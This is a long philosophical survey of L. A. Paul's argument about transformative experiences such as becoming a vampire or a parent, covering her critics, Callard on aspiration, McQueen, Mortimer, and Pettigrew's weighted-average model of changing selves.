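In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Paul (2019) retells the case that opens the book. Dracula appears at midnight and offers a person her only chance to become a vampire. She has prepared by touring Romanian castles and talking to Dracula's minions, who are charming and think she should obviously accept. A friend who is already a vampire admits that drinking blood seemed disgusting to him at first. He is sure she will be happy, but says she can't understand the value of being a vampire until she becomes one.

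Someone deciding whether to become a vampire can't know what a vampire's life is like, because no human does. She also has reason to think the change would alter what she wants. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, quote a passage from Paul's book about a vegetarian neighbour who practised Buddhism and hot yoga. A vampire bit the neighbour against her will, and she now says she loves her new life. Her enthusiasm may show that the life is good, or only that the bite changed her preferences.

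A transformative experience, in Paul's sense, involves two changes. The person learns what something is like, which Paul calls an epistemic transformation, and her core preferences or what it is like to be her change, which Paul calls a personal transformation. Someone who eats a durian, a pungent Asian fruit, for the first time learns how it tastes but otherwise stays the same. Becoming a vampire would transform her in both ways, and Paul thinks having a first child does too for most people. The two changes may be connected, since what a new parent learns on holding her baby may change her preferences.

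Ignorance of what an experience will be like and a change in values still cause separate difficulties. If Paul is right about her ignorance, the woman deciding whether to have a child has no sound basis for her present rating of 4 for parenthood, and she can't know that she would rate it 10 once she was a parent. Even if she knew both ratings, her earlier and later values would still conflict. Paul asks about the same conflict in the vampire's case: "Which preferences matter more?"

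### What only experience can teach

The philosopher Frank Jackson invented a scientist called Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and television she has learned every scientific fact about colour. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she still learns what it is like to see red. Jackson used the story to argue about whether the physical facts are all the facts. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015), Paul needs only the point that Mary could not have known beforehand what red looks like. Paul argues that Mary therefore could not have known whether red would delight or terrify her, or how strongly.

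Paul thinks a prospective parent is in Mary's position. Looking after other people's children teaches her how to hold a baby and change a nappy, but it doesn't produce the hormonal changes of pregnancy and new parenthood, or the experience of seeing and touching a child of her own.

Paul says that a woman deciding whether to have a child lacks knowledge of the subjective value of parenthood. Subjective value is the value an experience has for a person, which she knows by knowing what the experience is like. It covers the feelings, beliefs and desires that come with the experience as well as the bare sensations. A couple can know other values without knowing what parenthood is like, such as what it is worth to them to pass on their genes or to avoid adding to the world's population. Paul replies that the subjective value might be so high or so low that it outweighs everything else. If passing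 on her genes is worth 3 to a woman, and the experience of parenthood could be worth anything from −20 to 20, knowing the first value does little to settle whether she should have a child.

According to Villiger's 2024 overview of the debate, Paul thinks a person should work out the subjective value of each outcome by imagining living through it and seeing how she responds. She can do this only for kinds of experience she has already had.

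### The argument in steps

With these pieces in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. People want to make certain large personal choices by comparing what their lives would be like under each option.
2. Some of these choices involve a new kind of experience, and a person can't know what it is like before she has it.
3. If she doesn't know what an outcome would be like, she can't rationally give it a subjective value, even a rough one.
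4. Without that value she can't compare her options in the way she wanted to, so she can't rationally choose between them on that basis.
5. She could go by other people's reports or by statistics instead, but then her choice would not be authentic.
6. Therefore she can't make such a choice both rationally and authentically.

None of these steps involves a change of values. They apply even to trying durian, though that choice matters little and a curious person can just take a bite. Accepting Dracula's offer is irreversible and would shape the rest of a person's life, as would becoming a parent.

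Paul points out that decision rules designed for ignorance don't get around the fourth step, because they replace only the probabilities and still require values for the outcomes. Under the maximin rule, for example, a person chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A diner in the American Midwest can use it to choose plain steak over unusual seafood, because she has eaten bad seafood before and knows how much she dislikes it. But a person who has never tasted Vegemite, the salty Australian spread, has no value to put into the rule. Listing "delicious" and "disgusting" as the possible outcomes doesn't help, Paul argues, unless she knows how intense the delight or disgust would be.

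Paul also requires more of a rational choice than decision theory normally does. Friedman (2015) observes in *Epistemically Transformative Experience* that decision theory takes a person's preferences as given and prescribes how to act on them. If she strongly prefers to have a child, it is rational for her to have one, other things being equal, wherever the preference came from. Paul adds that rational preferences must rest on information about the outcomes. Friedman finds this plausible, because someone who prefers one new ice cream flavour to another without any idea what is in either does seem to have a defective preference. But Friedman says that if the conclusion is unwelcome, the fault lies with Paul's additions and not with decision theory.

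Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017), in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, also note that Paul's conclusion depends on what she regards as a cultural paradigm of rational decision-making. Paul accepts this limit. Her argument does not apply to people who had children because they needed an heir or more help on the farm, or who had them without choosing to, as was common before contraception was widely available.

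### From rational choice to authentic choice

Paul's article was circulating in its final form by 2013, before the book came out, and its conclusion is only about rationality. Paul argues that nobody can rationally choose to have a child, or to remain childless, based on what she thinks parenthood would be like. Paul also concludes that if someone who can't have children grieves because she expected parenthood to be fulfilling, her grief is not rational, though it is not wrong or blameworthy either. This is hard to accept, and one might reply that such a person may be grieving for the child rather than the experience.

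Paul does allow that the choice could be rational on other grounds. A prospective parent could set aside her own expectations and look at surveys. The surveys Paul cites suggested that parents with children at home were, on average, less satisfied with their lives than other people. One analysis found that no group of parents, even those with grown children, reported greater emotional well-being than people without children. Another study found higher life satisfaction among fathers but not among mothers, and Paul calls the evidence mixed.

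If the evidence clearly favoured remaining childless, Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy, would have to decide against having one. If it clearly favoured parenthood, Anne, who has always thought a child would make her miserable, would have to have one. Paul finds both decisions bizarre. On this approach, people can choose rationally only by ignoring their own feelings.

In the book, Paul turns this discomfort into a requirement that choices be authentic. People also want to choose "in a way that is true to ourselves", after assessing their preferences from their own point of view. For Paul, someone who decides by statistics is like someone who obeys a moral code she has never made her own. The book also concentrates on high-stakes choices, whereas the article included experiences as minor as tasting Vegemite for the first time.

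The new conclusion is more modest, because it allows that a choice based on statistics may be rational. It is also harder to refute, because a critic who shows that survey evidence can support a rational choice must now also show that the choice would be authentic.

### Similar experiences and better imaginations

Several critics deny that a prospective parent is as ignorant as Mary. Harman (2015) argues in *Transformative experiences and reliance on moral testimony* that people can understand pregnancy and parenthood before going through them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harman's examples include helping to raise a much younger sibling and watching a close friend become a parent.

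In *We Can Make Rational Decisions to Have a Child*, Krishnamurthy breaks parenthood down into parts, such as caring for someone, playing with them, laughing with them and being angry with them. Most adults have done all of these. Krishnamurthy compares such an adult to a Mary who has grown up in a pink room. This Mary has never seen red, but pink is similar enough to give her some idea of whether she will like red.

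Paul has two replies. The first is that loving one's own child differs in kind from loving anyone else's. Krishnamurthy answers that every experience is unique in some way, even eating chocolate ice cream on a particular day in a particular mood. If that were enough to make an experience unknowable, people could hardly choose anything rationally. The comparison seems a little unfair to Paul, since a first child differs from a babysitting job far more than today's ice cream differs from last week's. But it shows that novelty comes in degrees, so Paul needs to say how much of it makes an experience unknowable.

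The other reply is that if Harman's earlier experiences were close enough to parenthood, having a child was not transformative for her, because the transformation had already happened. This preserves the principle, but the argument would no longer apply to everyone deciding whether to have a child. It might apply to a man who has never held a baby, but not to his sister, who brought up their younger brothers.

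Amy Kind and Nomy Arpaly focus instead on the imagination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kind thinks a skilled imaginer can start from babysitting and gradually work up to imagining parenthood, and that some people are better at this than others. Arpaly blames "crappy" imaginations. Few people have realized that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach, though they know everything they need to work it out. People can also trust their imaginations too much. A depressed person's relatives may disbelieve him because they think they already know what depression is like.

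Arpaly's explanation offers limited comfort to a prospective parent with a poor imagination, who will picture parenthood wrongly even if a better picture was possible in principle. It does suggest that she should distrust her picture and listen to parents. Appeals to similar experiences or to imagination don't work well for a person who was born blind and is considering an operation that would let him see. He has no similar experiences to build on, and it is doubtful that he could imagine red however hard he tried.

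### Knowing the value without the experience

Dougherty and colleagues grant that nobody knows beforehand what a transformative experience is like, but deny that a rational choice requires this knowledge. In their main example, Mary hears of a fairground attraction called the Mystery Closet, which gives customers an experience so rare that almost none of them has had it before. Entry is free, and every one of thousands of customers has reported valuing the experience greatly. Mary has no idea what happens in the closet, but she has excellent evidence that she would value it, so it would be rational for her to go in.

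People can also judge the value of an experience by watching others have it. Anyone who sees a dog racing along a beach with its tail wagging can tell that it is enjoying itself, without knowing what it is like to be a dog.

Mixed evidence of this sort can still guide a choice. Suppose half of those who eat durian quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating. If Mary would assign these outcomes utilities of 4 and −2, and not eating it 0, then trying it has an expected utility of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1, and she should try it.

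Paul accepts that people can rationally rely on testimony in these cases, but says that in transformative choices people often disagree widely about what the outcome is worth. Dougherty and colleagues agree that this makes a choice difficult, but deny that the novelty of the experience causes the difficulty. They borrow an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls out of a bag a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste. Everyone knows what toothpaste is like, but it is still hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste.

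They also distinguish not knowing what an experience is like from not knowing which experience one will have. In the book, Paul imagines a new vampire who discovers that she can't stand chicken blood and craves human blood, which polite vampire society forbids. The difficulty here is that she can't predict which tastes she will acquire, and decision theory exists to deal with that kind of uncertainty. The same seems true of many worries about parenthood, such as whether the birth will bring joy or postnatal depression.

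Pettigrew shows how to put this uncertainty into the calculation. In the blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I*, he begins with a person who will either receive or lose £5 if she enters a room. She doesn't know what entering is worth to her, but she can list the two possibilities and give each a probability. She can't do the same with the possible tastes of Vegemite, because some may be unlike anything she has tasted, but she can list the possible utilities of tasting it, because they are just numbers.

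Suppose 70% of parents like the woman in our example rate parenthood 10 and the other 30% rate it 1. If she has no other evidence, she can expect parenthood to have a utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3, which is less than the 8 she gives the child-free life. If 80% rated it 10 and the rest rated it 1, its expected utility would be 8.2, which is more than 8. She can do this calculation without knowing what parenthood feels like.

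Paul raises doubts about the percentages, partly because many societies pressure parents to say they are happy. Harman considers a related worry, that parents may mistake their reasonable gladness that their children exist for a sign that their own lives are going well. But Harman thinks it is generally reasonable to trust what people say about the value of their lives. Pettigrew adds that a careful reasoner can allow for unreliable reports by giving them less weight.

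The other doubt is whether the parents in the survey are enough like the woman herself. Sarah Moss has developed this point in Paul's defence. In a made-up example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who isn't sure whether she will have an epidural doesn't know that her own chance is one in two, because she might be one of those who decline it. There may be many such groups among parents, and perhaps nobody yet knows which traits define them.

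Moss's argument is a good reason to deny that a prospective parent knows her chances, but the parent may not need to know them to choose rationally. Pettigrew notes that a doctor has the same trouble deciding whether a drug will help a particular patient, and nobody concludes that she can't prescribe rationally. Sharadin (2015) argues that reasonable expectations about what an outcome would be like are enough to make a choice rational, and a person can have those without knowledge in Moss's demanding sense.

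### Reasons that don't depend on what it is like

Some people can choose rationally without estimating the subjective value. Rachel McKinnon gives the example of gender transition. Many trans people suffer from severe depression before they transition and are at risk of suicide. Such a person may not know what life after transition will be like, but if her present life is bad enough, she can rationally choose to transition. This reasoning doesn't help the woman in our example, because she is content with her child-free life.

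Krishnamurthy imagines one of the last two members of a dying culture, who has a child because she believes she owes it to her people. She might say that it doesn't matter what parenthood is like for her. Paul accepts that she can choose rationally, but replies that people don't usually decide to have children this way. Paul gives a similar answer to McKinnon's case, saying that the person isn't choosing based on what the new life will be like.

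These replies save Paul's conclusion by restricting it to people who do choose on that basis, and how many do is open to dispute. Villiger reports that Bykvist and Stefánsson call someone a "texture fetishist" if, for her, an outcome's value depends very largely on how it feels to experience it. Most prospective parents presumably care how parenthood would feel, but also whether they would be good at it and whether the child would have a good life.

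### Does borrowed evidence make a choice inauthentic?

If testimony can tell a person roughly what a new life would be worth to her, Paul's argument has to rest on authenticity. Paul holds that a person chooses authentically only if she assigns the values herself. A woman who relies on a survey uses values that other people assigned to their own lives. Paul (2019) replies to critics that someone can tell a woman she will be happier if she becomes a mother, but she still won't know what being a mother will be like.

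Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, answers that the woman making the choice is using the survey to find out about herself. If she learned that everyone in it had values drastically different from hers in every other part of life, she would stop relying on it, whereas someone who simply deferred to the majority would continue. He concludes that her choice isn't like obedience to an alien moral code, because she is still trying to do what she herself considers best.

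Dougherty and colleagues suggest that Paul conflates two senses in which a decision can be first-personal. A person may imagine the outcomes from the inside, or she may aim to satisfy her own preferences. Authenticity plausibly requires the second, and she can use any good evidence to do it. Friedman asks what could be inauthentic about a woman who has a child because she has badly wanted one for as long as she can remember, whether or not she has pictured the life in detail.

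Paul does make an exception. Someone who has never tried heroin can authentically refuse it, because scientists can predict with very high accuracy that the long-term results would be bad for her. Paul calls this "reflective replacement". Friedman similarly points out that a person can prefer not to be mauled by a shark without ever having met one. But if accurate evidence can replace imagination here, less accurate evidence seems only to make a choice riskier, not inauthentic. To answer this objection, Paul needs a satisfactory definition of authentic choice, which Villiger notes the debate still lacks.

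### Choosing in order to find out

Paul proposes that the person ask whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like and who she would become, instead of whether life as a parent would be better than life without children. Paul calls this choosing for revelation. The discovery has value whether the life turns out well or badly, so a person who wants it can choose the experience rationally. She can also choose it authentically, because the wish is her own. Someone who prefers to keep the life she has can rationally decline.

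This works well for the choice to try durian. Krishnamurthy makes much the same point about someone who likes trying new things and has never had Indian food. She can be glad she tried it even if she doesn't enjoy the meal.

The appeal to revelation works less well when more is at stake. Paul argued that the unknown subjective value of parenthood could swamp any known value, and critics ask why it could not also swamp the value of discovery. A woman might find out what parenthood is like through twenty years of misery and reasonably think the knowledge was not worth it. Revelation also gives little guidance to someone choosing between two transformative options, such as joining the army and entering a monastery, because she would discover something either way.

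Perhaps the most serious objection is that choosing for the sake of revelation leaves out the claims of a child or a spouse. *Choosing to be changed* argues that people who chose for revelation alone would overlook morally relevant reasons and their own practical identities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Paul could call this a moral objection, which would apply equally to someone who chose out of self-interest.

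That is a fair reply, but it shows only that both ways of choosing are incomplete. Discovery may even be the worse motive. A man who has a child to find out what kind of father he would be gets what he wanted even if he turns out to be cold and impatient, whereas a man who has one to be happy will usually need to get on well with the child.

### Evidence from past desires

Villiger (2023), in *Rational transformative decision-making*, accepts that an unknown subjective value could outweigh the known ones, and looks for evidence that it will at least be positive. Suppose a man badly wanted to go to university, and later to emigrate. He did both, and each changed him in ways he couldn't have foreseen and turned out well. He now wants a child, and parents who also wanted one tell him that they value being parents. Villiger argues that the man can infer from this that parenthood has a positive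 expected subjective value for him. He can then rationally choose it, provided its other value is at least as high as the total value of any alternative.

This goes further than a survey because part of the evidence is the man's own history. Villiger holds that the method can make the choice authentic in Paul's sense. But the condition is strict. If the man gives his child-free life a total value of 8, parenthood must be worth at least 8 to him even without counting how it would feel. The method also doesn't help the woman in our example, since it applies only to changes a person desires, and she doesn't want a child.

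The evidence is also less independent than it looks, because the man uses his current values to judge that emigrating turned out well, and emigrating helped to form those values. As in Harman's Army Reserves case, his record would carry more weight if it included benefits he already cared about before he left.

### What remains of the argument

Paul has not shown that people can't rationally decide whether to become parents. They can use testimony, similar experiences and reasons unrelated to how parenthood feels, and doing so probably doesn't make their choices inauthentic. Her argument does support the narrower claim that a person can't rationally rely on imagination to choose a life unlike anything she has known. This claim is most convincing for gaining a new sense or becoming a vampire. It applies only partly to parenthood, and more to some people than to others.

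These objections are nearly all about ignorance, so they don't resolve the problem of changing values. In Pettigrew's calculation, the woman could use the survey to estimate how much she would probably value parenthood once she was a parent. But the survey gave her no reason to use that figure instead of the 4 she gives parenthood now. Dougherty and colleagues leave this problem open, and regard it as a familiar one that would arise even if nobody ever had a new kind of experience.

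Authenticity doesn't clearly favour the earlier standpoint. Paul writes that someone who becomes a vampire simply because she would be happy as one is not considering her own current preferences. But Pettigrew finds it unclear whether authenticity forbids a person to defer to her own future values, or only to other people's. Choosing for the sake of revelation doesn't settle which standpoint to use either. The wish to discover a new life belongs to the person she is now, and the person she becomes may not think the discovery was worth what she gave up.

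## Callard on learning to value something on purpose, 2016 to 2025

Ullmann-Margalit and Paul both treat a change of values as a single step from one person's outlook to another's. The philosopher Agnes Callard objects that many such changes are gradual. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), she described people who set out to care about something before they can fully see its value. They may work at it for years, and in the meantime they fully hold neither the old outlook nor the new one. Callard developed the idea in her 2018 book *Aspiration*.

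Callard thinks that even becoming a parent can be like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she sees the evening a couple may remember saying "let's go for it" as part of a longer process, because people often think hard about parenthood and learn all they can about it first. In *Aspiration*, a review of the book, Thomason adds that the process can go in fits and starts, and that it would be a mistake to equate the transformation with the decision.

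### Aspiration, self-cultivation and being changed

Believing that something is valuable is different from valuing it. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard (2017) says that she believes opera is valuable, but that people who know her would be mystified if she went all the way to Germany to hear some. Someone who values opera also responds to it emotionally, sees it as a reason to do things, and thinks these responses are warranted.

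Aspiration is the deliberate effort to acquire a new value for its own sake. Sheila, one of Callard's examples, has long been single, and her life is complete on its own terms. She starts dating because she suspects those terms are a bit narrow. Unlike Ullmann-Margalit's drifters, she knows what she is looking for, though she can't say exactly what she would gain from it.

Callard contrasts this with self-cultivation, in which a person changes herself to serve a value she already has. For example, Callard gave up vegetarianism after visiting relatives in Hungary, because she kept refusing the meat they had cooked and thought a good guest should enjoy her food. She knew in advance what she would gain, since she already valued hospitality. Other changes simply happen to people, as when someone gradually loses her accent while living abroad.

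Some philosophers would say that aspiration must be one of these other kinds of change. If a value follows from a person's old values, it isn't new. If it doesn't, her old values can't have guided her towards it, so she seems not to have acquired it by her own efforts. Callard, who adapts this argument from the philosopher Galen Strawson, replies that it overlooks people who partly grasp a value and are trying to grasp it better. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of the 2018 book, Callard takes how hard they have to try as evidence that the change is their own work. They struggle to stay interested, and they keep trying to get something right without knowing exactly what that would involve.

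### The music student

Callard's main example is a class in music appreciation. One student wants a good grade, and would be happy to get it without coming to care about music. Another wants to love music but doesn't yet, so she needs encouragement that a music lover wouldn't. She promises herself chocolate if she listens a little longer, and imagines walking into a concert hall as someone who appreciates what she hears.

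The second student can't fully explain why she is listening to a symphony by mentioning only her grade, which would make her sound like the first student, or by saying that music is worth hearing for its own sake, which would claim a love she doesn't have. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, quotes Callard's solution, that the student acts on one reason with two "faces". The proximate face is what appeals to her now, such as the grade or the chocolate. The distal face is the value of music as she will understand it if she succeeds. Callard calls a reason of this kind proleptic, meaning that it is a provisional reason for pursuing something whose value the person knows she doesn't yet fully grasp.

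The reason she can state now keeps her going until she can feel the fuller reason it stands in for. In the first week, the chocolate may be all that keeps her in her chair. A month later she might recognise a melory when it returns in a different key and want to hear what happens to it next. By the spring she may have forgotten about the chocolate. The grade and the chocolate matter to her only as long as they help her learn to care about the music. She would refuse a crib sheet that guaranteed top marks without any listening, whereas the first student would gladly take it.

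### Does she need a new kind of reason?

Callard concludes that some reasons can't be derived from a person's present desires, however well she reasons. Katsafanas is not convinced, and gives the example of learning to love running. At first it was gruelling, but it offered time outdoors, a challenge and a chance to clear the mind. With practice it became easier and brought new pleasures, such as a sense of control over fatigue. There were ordinary reasons to run at every stage, although the reasons changed. The music student may have ordinary reasons too. For instance, people she respects may love music, and she may want to understand why. She can't say much about the value she is pursuing, but people are often vague about their goals.

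Callard expects critics to redescribe her examples in this way, and offers higher education as an example that is harder to redescribe. Students can't simply be customers who know what they want, because they go to college partly to learn what is worth wanting. They are also too old for their teachers to decide this for them. Callard went from physics to classics as an undergraduate, and many of her students had not heard of philosophy before they arrived. A critic might say that they enrolled out of curiosity, which is an ordinary desire. Callard replies that ordinary curiosity extends only to what a person already thinks there is to learn, and that a curiosity that kept expanding would be a form of aspiration. The remaining disagreement seems to be largely about whether to call this expanding curiosity a desire or an aspiration.

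Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, objects instead that Callard's aspirants hardly seem to want the things they pursue. If the student already gets some pleasure from music, that pleasure can explain why she continues, and there is no puzzle. If she gets none, and merely believes that music has value, it is hard to see why she started. Wolfson thinks there would be little harm in calling such a person irrational.

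Wolfson's first description probably fits most people who learn to love music, since something in the music has usually already moved them and that is why they persist. It also preserves the part of Callard's account that matters most for judging a change of values, which is that the student already shares a little of the music lover's concern and thinks of her own appreciation as incomplete.

### The earlier self answers to the later one

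On Callard's account, the student's earlier standpoint therefore has less authority than her later one. Suppose she now gives an evening of chamber music a utility of 2 and an evening with friends 6, but would give the music 9 if she came to love it. By her present utilities, she should see her friends. But she suspects that her 2 reflects how little she can hear in the music so far, and she holds herself to the standards of the music lover she is trying to become. Rosen (2019) makes the general point in *Matt Rosen ’20 reviews a recent book through a philosophical lens* that the self a person aspires to be justifies what she does now.

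Callard's account would help with the problem that the woman deciding whether to have a child would later endorse whichever life she chose. Callard can say that a parent's values should count for someone who is already trying to acquire them. Her account also gives the woman a reason to have a child in particular. Callard complains that Paul's proposal, to choose for the sake of discovery, gives the same reason for having a child as for emigrating.

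But the woman in our example is not trying to acquire a parent's values. She gives parenthood a 4 and doesn't suspect that she is missing anything, so Callard's account gives her no reason to have a child. Someone else might want to become a devoted parent and also want to become someone who is happy living alone and traveling. She could aspire to either, and the two later selves would give her opposite advice. Callard holds that people resolve such conflicts by aspiring. But as Wolfson points out, Callard admits at the end of her book that she hasn't explained how they settle on a direction.

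### Sudden changes, bad aims and abandoned efforts

Suppose a man loses his sight in an accident and over the next few years comes to care much less about his career and more about his family. Callard counts a change as a person's own work only if he makes it because he sees a reason to be in the changed condition. The man had no such reason before the accident, so his earlier self was not answerable to the person he became. We can't tell from Callard's account which of them is right about how much his career matters. The account may apply to him later if, say, he decides to learn to love the piano and starts working at it.

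Some sudden changes are welcome, and people rarely wish they had fallen in love more deliberately. Wolfson argues that aspiration also depends on something unchosen, because nobody can simply make herself feel drawn to philosophy or music. If so, deliberate and sudden changes differ less than Callard suggests.

Aspiring to something bad raises a more serious difficulty. A teenager who admires the local gangsters might run errands for them, study how they talk, and feel ashamed when violence makes him feel sick. Much like the music student, he has a dim sense of a way of life he wants to appreciate fully. In *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, another chapter of her book, Callard denies that he is aspiring. On her view, aspiration is a way of learning what is valuable, and he can't learn the value of something that has none. Wolfson finds this moralistic, and thinks a gangster's code of silence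 can be a value in the sense that people organise their lives around it.

Callard needs some restriction like this, since otherwise the hardened gangster the teenager hopes to become would have the authority to judge the teenager's squeamishness. But the restriction weakens her answer to the question of standpoint. If the later self has authority only when it is right about what is valuable, we have to know what is valuable before we can tell whether to defer to it. In her 2017 essay, Callard assumes that the changes she discusses are for the better. Ines, who joined the commune, could not assume that. She too might have felt that she only half understood what she was reaching for, and that the older members saw it clearly.

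Callard herself gave up an aspiration halfway. In her early twenties she began a doctorate in classics at Berkeley. She translated thousands of pages, and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. She began to see the value of the work, and felt grateful to the scribes who had copied the texts for centuries. Then she left for philosophy. If only becoming an accomplished classicist could justify her effort, nothing did, because she never became one. The value of classics more plausibly justified it, especially since she had begun to appreciate that value, and in that case the justification doesn't depend on any later self.

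It can also be unclear whether giving up is a failure. A music student who quits after a year may have been lazy, or may have realised that she only wanted to impress her teacher. The conflict between standpoints returns when someone abandons an aspiration, because the music lover this student might have become would say that she quit too soon, while the person she actually becomes may say that she was right to quit.

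### Choosing from present commitments

McQueen's *Choosing to be changed*, from 2017, proposes nearly the opposite. A person should look mainly to her practical identity, meaning the values, commitments and social roles she has now and endorses on reflection. Someone who values friendship will miss a football match to comfort a friend whose mother has died, and doesn't need to imagine how each evening would feel. Similarly, Julia, a doctor in a small English town, may be unable to tell what working in a Syrian war hospital would be like or how it would change her. But she knows that she values being a doctor and helping people in need, which gives her a good reason to go.

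A prospective parent can ask herself similar questions. She has reasons to have a child if she values family life and caring for others, and reasons not to if she values solitude, travel and sleeping late at weekends. Having a child may change what she values, but McQueen asks why that should matter to her now if she can neither predict nor control the change. The change matters to someone who wants the best possible experience, but not to someone who mainly wants to act with integrity, in keeping with what she cares about. If her present values are evenly divided, she can let her curiosity about the new life break the tie.

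This is convincing for Julia, because her patients will need treatment whatever she later thinks of the work. It is less convincing for the woman in our example, who can predict how her values will change. She knows that she would give parenthood a 10 and might live with the result for fifty years. Her integrity may be a reason to give extra weight to her present rating of 4, but it doesn't show that she should ignore the 10.

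The two proposals often lead to the same conclusion. The music student already wants to love music, so she can take the class as an expression of who she is now. The proposals differ on Sheila, whose present values and roles give her no particular reason to start dating. She could do so out of curiosity on McQueen's account, though McQueen thinks curiosity is a poor main reason for starting a life with someone. Callard would let her act on her suspicion that she is missing something valuable.

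### Relying on other people

McQueen and Callard both start from a person who has values of her own, or is at least working towards them. Mortimer (2025), in *Becoming authentic*, asks how anyone could come to have a self of her own. Paul wanted people to make transformative choices authentically, in a way that is true to themselves. Mortimer argues that this requires an authentic self, which a person gets only by having made authentic choices. Young children have made no such choices, because their values come from their upbringing and genes. It seems to follow that they can never make a first authentic choice, and so that nobody is ever authentic.

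Mortimer illustrates the problem with Hana, a teenager whose parents and community have always controlled her. If she decides what to do by her present values, those people still control her indirectly, but if she sets her values aside, she has nothing to decide by. Mortimer's solution is that a self is partly made up of other people. The philosopher Yasuo Deguchi compares the individual to the head of an organisation, who makes the final decision after its departments have deliberated. Later in the story, Hana has married into an abusive family and plans her escape with a social worker who has become her friend. Mortimer thinks this choice can be authentic because the friend is by then part of Hana's self.

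One can accept much of this without believing that friends are literally parts of a person. Callard also thinks that aspirants need mentors, and remembers a teacher who would listen intently to her and then say only, "Another sentence." To her surprise, Callard always had one. The teacher helped her think without supplying the thoughts.

Not every mentor has this effect. Mortimer says that adults should rely on others less, and more critically, than children do, and that a controlling family can destroy the self-trust a person needs to form her own view. Ines would insist that she trusts her leader, so trust alone is not enough. A better test would be whether she can still disagree with him and think a question through when he is not there.

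Mortimer advises a prospective parent to involve people who have already made the choice. They can give her information, and their changed values can help her judge how much each piece of it matters. But friends who decided against children have also made a choice, and they would tell her to weigh the same facts differently. If both groups are part of her self, then her self already contains the disagreement she is trying to settle.

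## Pettigrew's average of earlier and later selves, 2015 to 2022

A person whose earlier and later values conflict can treat the conflict as a disagreement within a group and look for a compromise. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes that such a person think of herself as a series of selves, each with the values she has at one time. The self who has to choose does so on behalf of them all, much as the head of an activist collective chooses for members with different aims. She evaluates each life open to her by taking a weighted average of the utilities her selves assign to it.

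### Theories that need no compromise

Pettigrew first considers theories on which the selves don't really disagree, or on which something other than a compromise settles the matter. One is Stigler and Becker's idea that a person's basic values never change. Pettigrew accepts it for simple cases, such as a taste for rollercoasters that fades with age. His brother once jokingly refused to learn to like broccoli because he would end up eating it, and he hated it, which overlooks that he would then enjoy it.

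One could extend this idea to every case and judge each moment of a life by how far the person gets what she wants at that moment. Pettigrew objects that this theory can count against working towards something one values, which he thinks is perfectly rational. Chinara badly wants to have written a novel but takes no pleasure in writing, and she knows that authors tend to stop caring about a book once they finish it. At no moment would she get something she then wanted, so the theory counts against starting. Pettigrew also objects that the theory makes it too easy to give up one's values. Aneri would have to join the police, because the job would suit her new values very slightly better than conservation work suits her present ones. Pettigrew doubts that someone really values a thing if she would abandon it for any values that were easier to satisfy.

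Another theory lets the person's preferences about her own preferences decide. These often change too, and Pettigrew asks why they should prevail even when they stay the same. Someone who enjoys reality television and wishes she preferred Handel could work on her taste in music, or she could drop the wish. He compares her to a person who believes that the temperature is below 15°C and denies that it is below 30°C. That person has to change something, but the inconsistency doesn't determine which belief should go. A defender might say that higher-order preferences carry more weight because they come from reflection. Pettigrew answers that reflection can remove a contradiction from a person's values, but if they were already consistent, it is unclear whether the old or the new values should determine what counts as an improvement. Strohmaier (2021), in a review of the book, suggests that readers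 may want more than three pages on higher-order utilities, especially since the topic returns in a late chapter.

On a third theory, each outcome has one correct utility, and a person's values are her estimates of these utilities. A new parent who says that holding her baby taught her the importance of family would be reporting a discovery. Pettigrew shows how this could remove the conflict in the case of Effie, who is twenty and thinking of joining the army. She considers it equally likely that the true value of an army career is 9 or 1, so she gives it 5. She expects that by thirty she will be 90% confident of one figure or the other. She will then value the career at 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 or at 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. These are equally likely and average 5, so her present valuation already equals her expected later valuation.

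Fernando is different because he already knows that he will come to favour his children over charity. He should change his mind today if the change will come from learning something, but a predictable change of opinion need not come from learning. For example, someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms shouldn't adopt in advance whatever she expects to believe once they take effect. Pettigrew mainly objects that the theory requires an implausibly strong kind of objectivity. There would have to be a correct figure for exactly how much an evening with friends is worth compared with an evening with one's child, and the prospective parent's 4 would be an estimate of it.

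### The average and the parenthood numbers

Pettigrew calls the utilities a person has at a particular time her local utilities, and those she should use for decisions her global utilities. The global utility of a life *o* is

G(*o*) = w<sub>1</sub>U<sub>1</sub>(*o*) + w<sub>2</sub>U<sub>2</sub>(*o*) + … + w<sub>n</sub>U<sub>n</sub>(*o*).

Here U<sub>1</sub>(*o*) is the utility that the first self gives to the whole of that life, w<sub>1</sub> is that self's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The sum includes only the selves who exist in that life. If the person isn't sure which life an option will lead to, she multiplies each life's global utility by its probability and adds the results. She averages her selves' utilities but not their probabilities, using only her present ones. Pettigrew argues that her present probabilities should already account for what she used to believe and what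 she expects to learn.

For the woman deciding whether to have a child, let w be the total weight on her present values. Parenthood scores 4w + 10(1 − w), or 10 − 6w. The child-free life scores 8 whatever the weights are, because her values never change if she stays child-free. Parenthood therefore scores higher only if w is below one-third. With equal weights, parenthood scores 7, so she should stay child-free. The 2 that a parent would give the child-free life is not counted, because she would have a parent's values only if she had the child.

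Bricker's theory gives the same results if w is the share of her adult years she spends with her present values. That is why it produced a tie at 40, a third of the way from 20 to 80.

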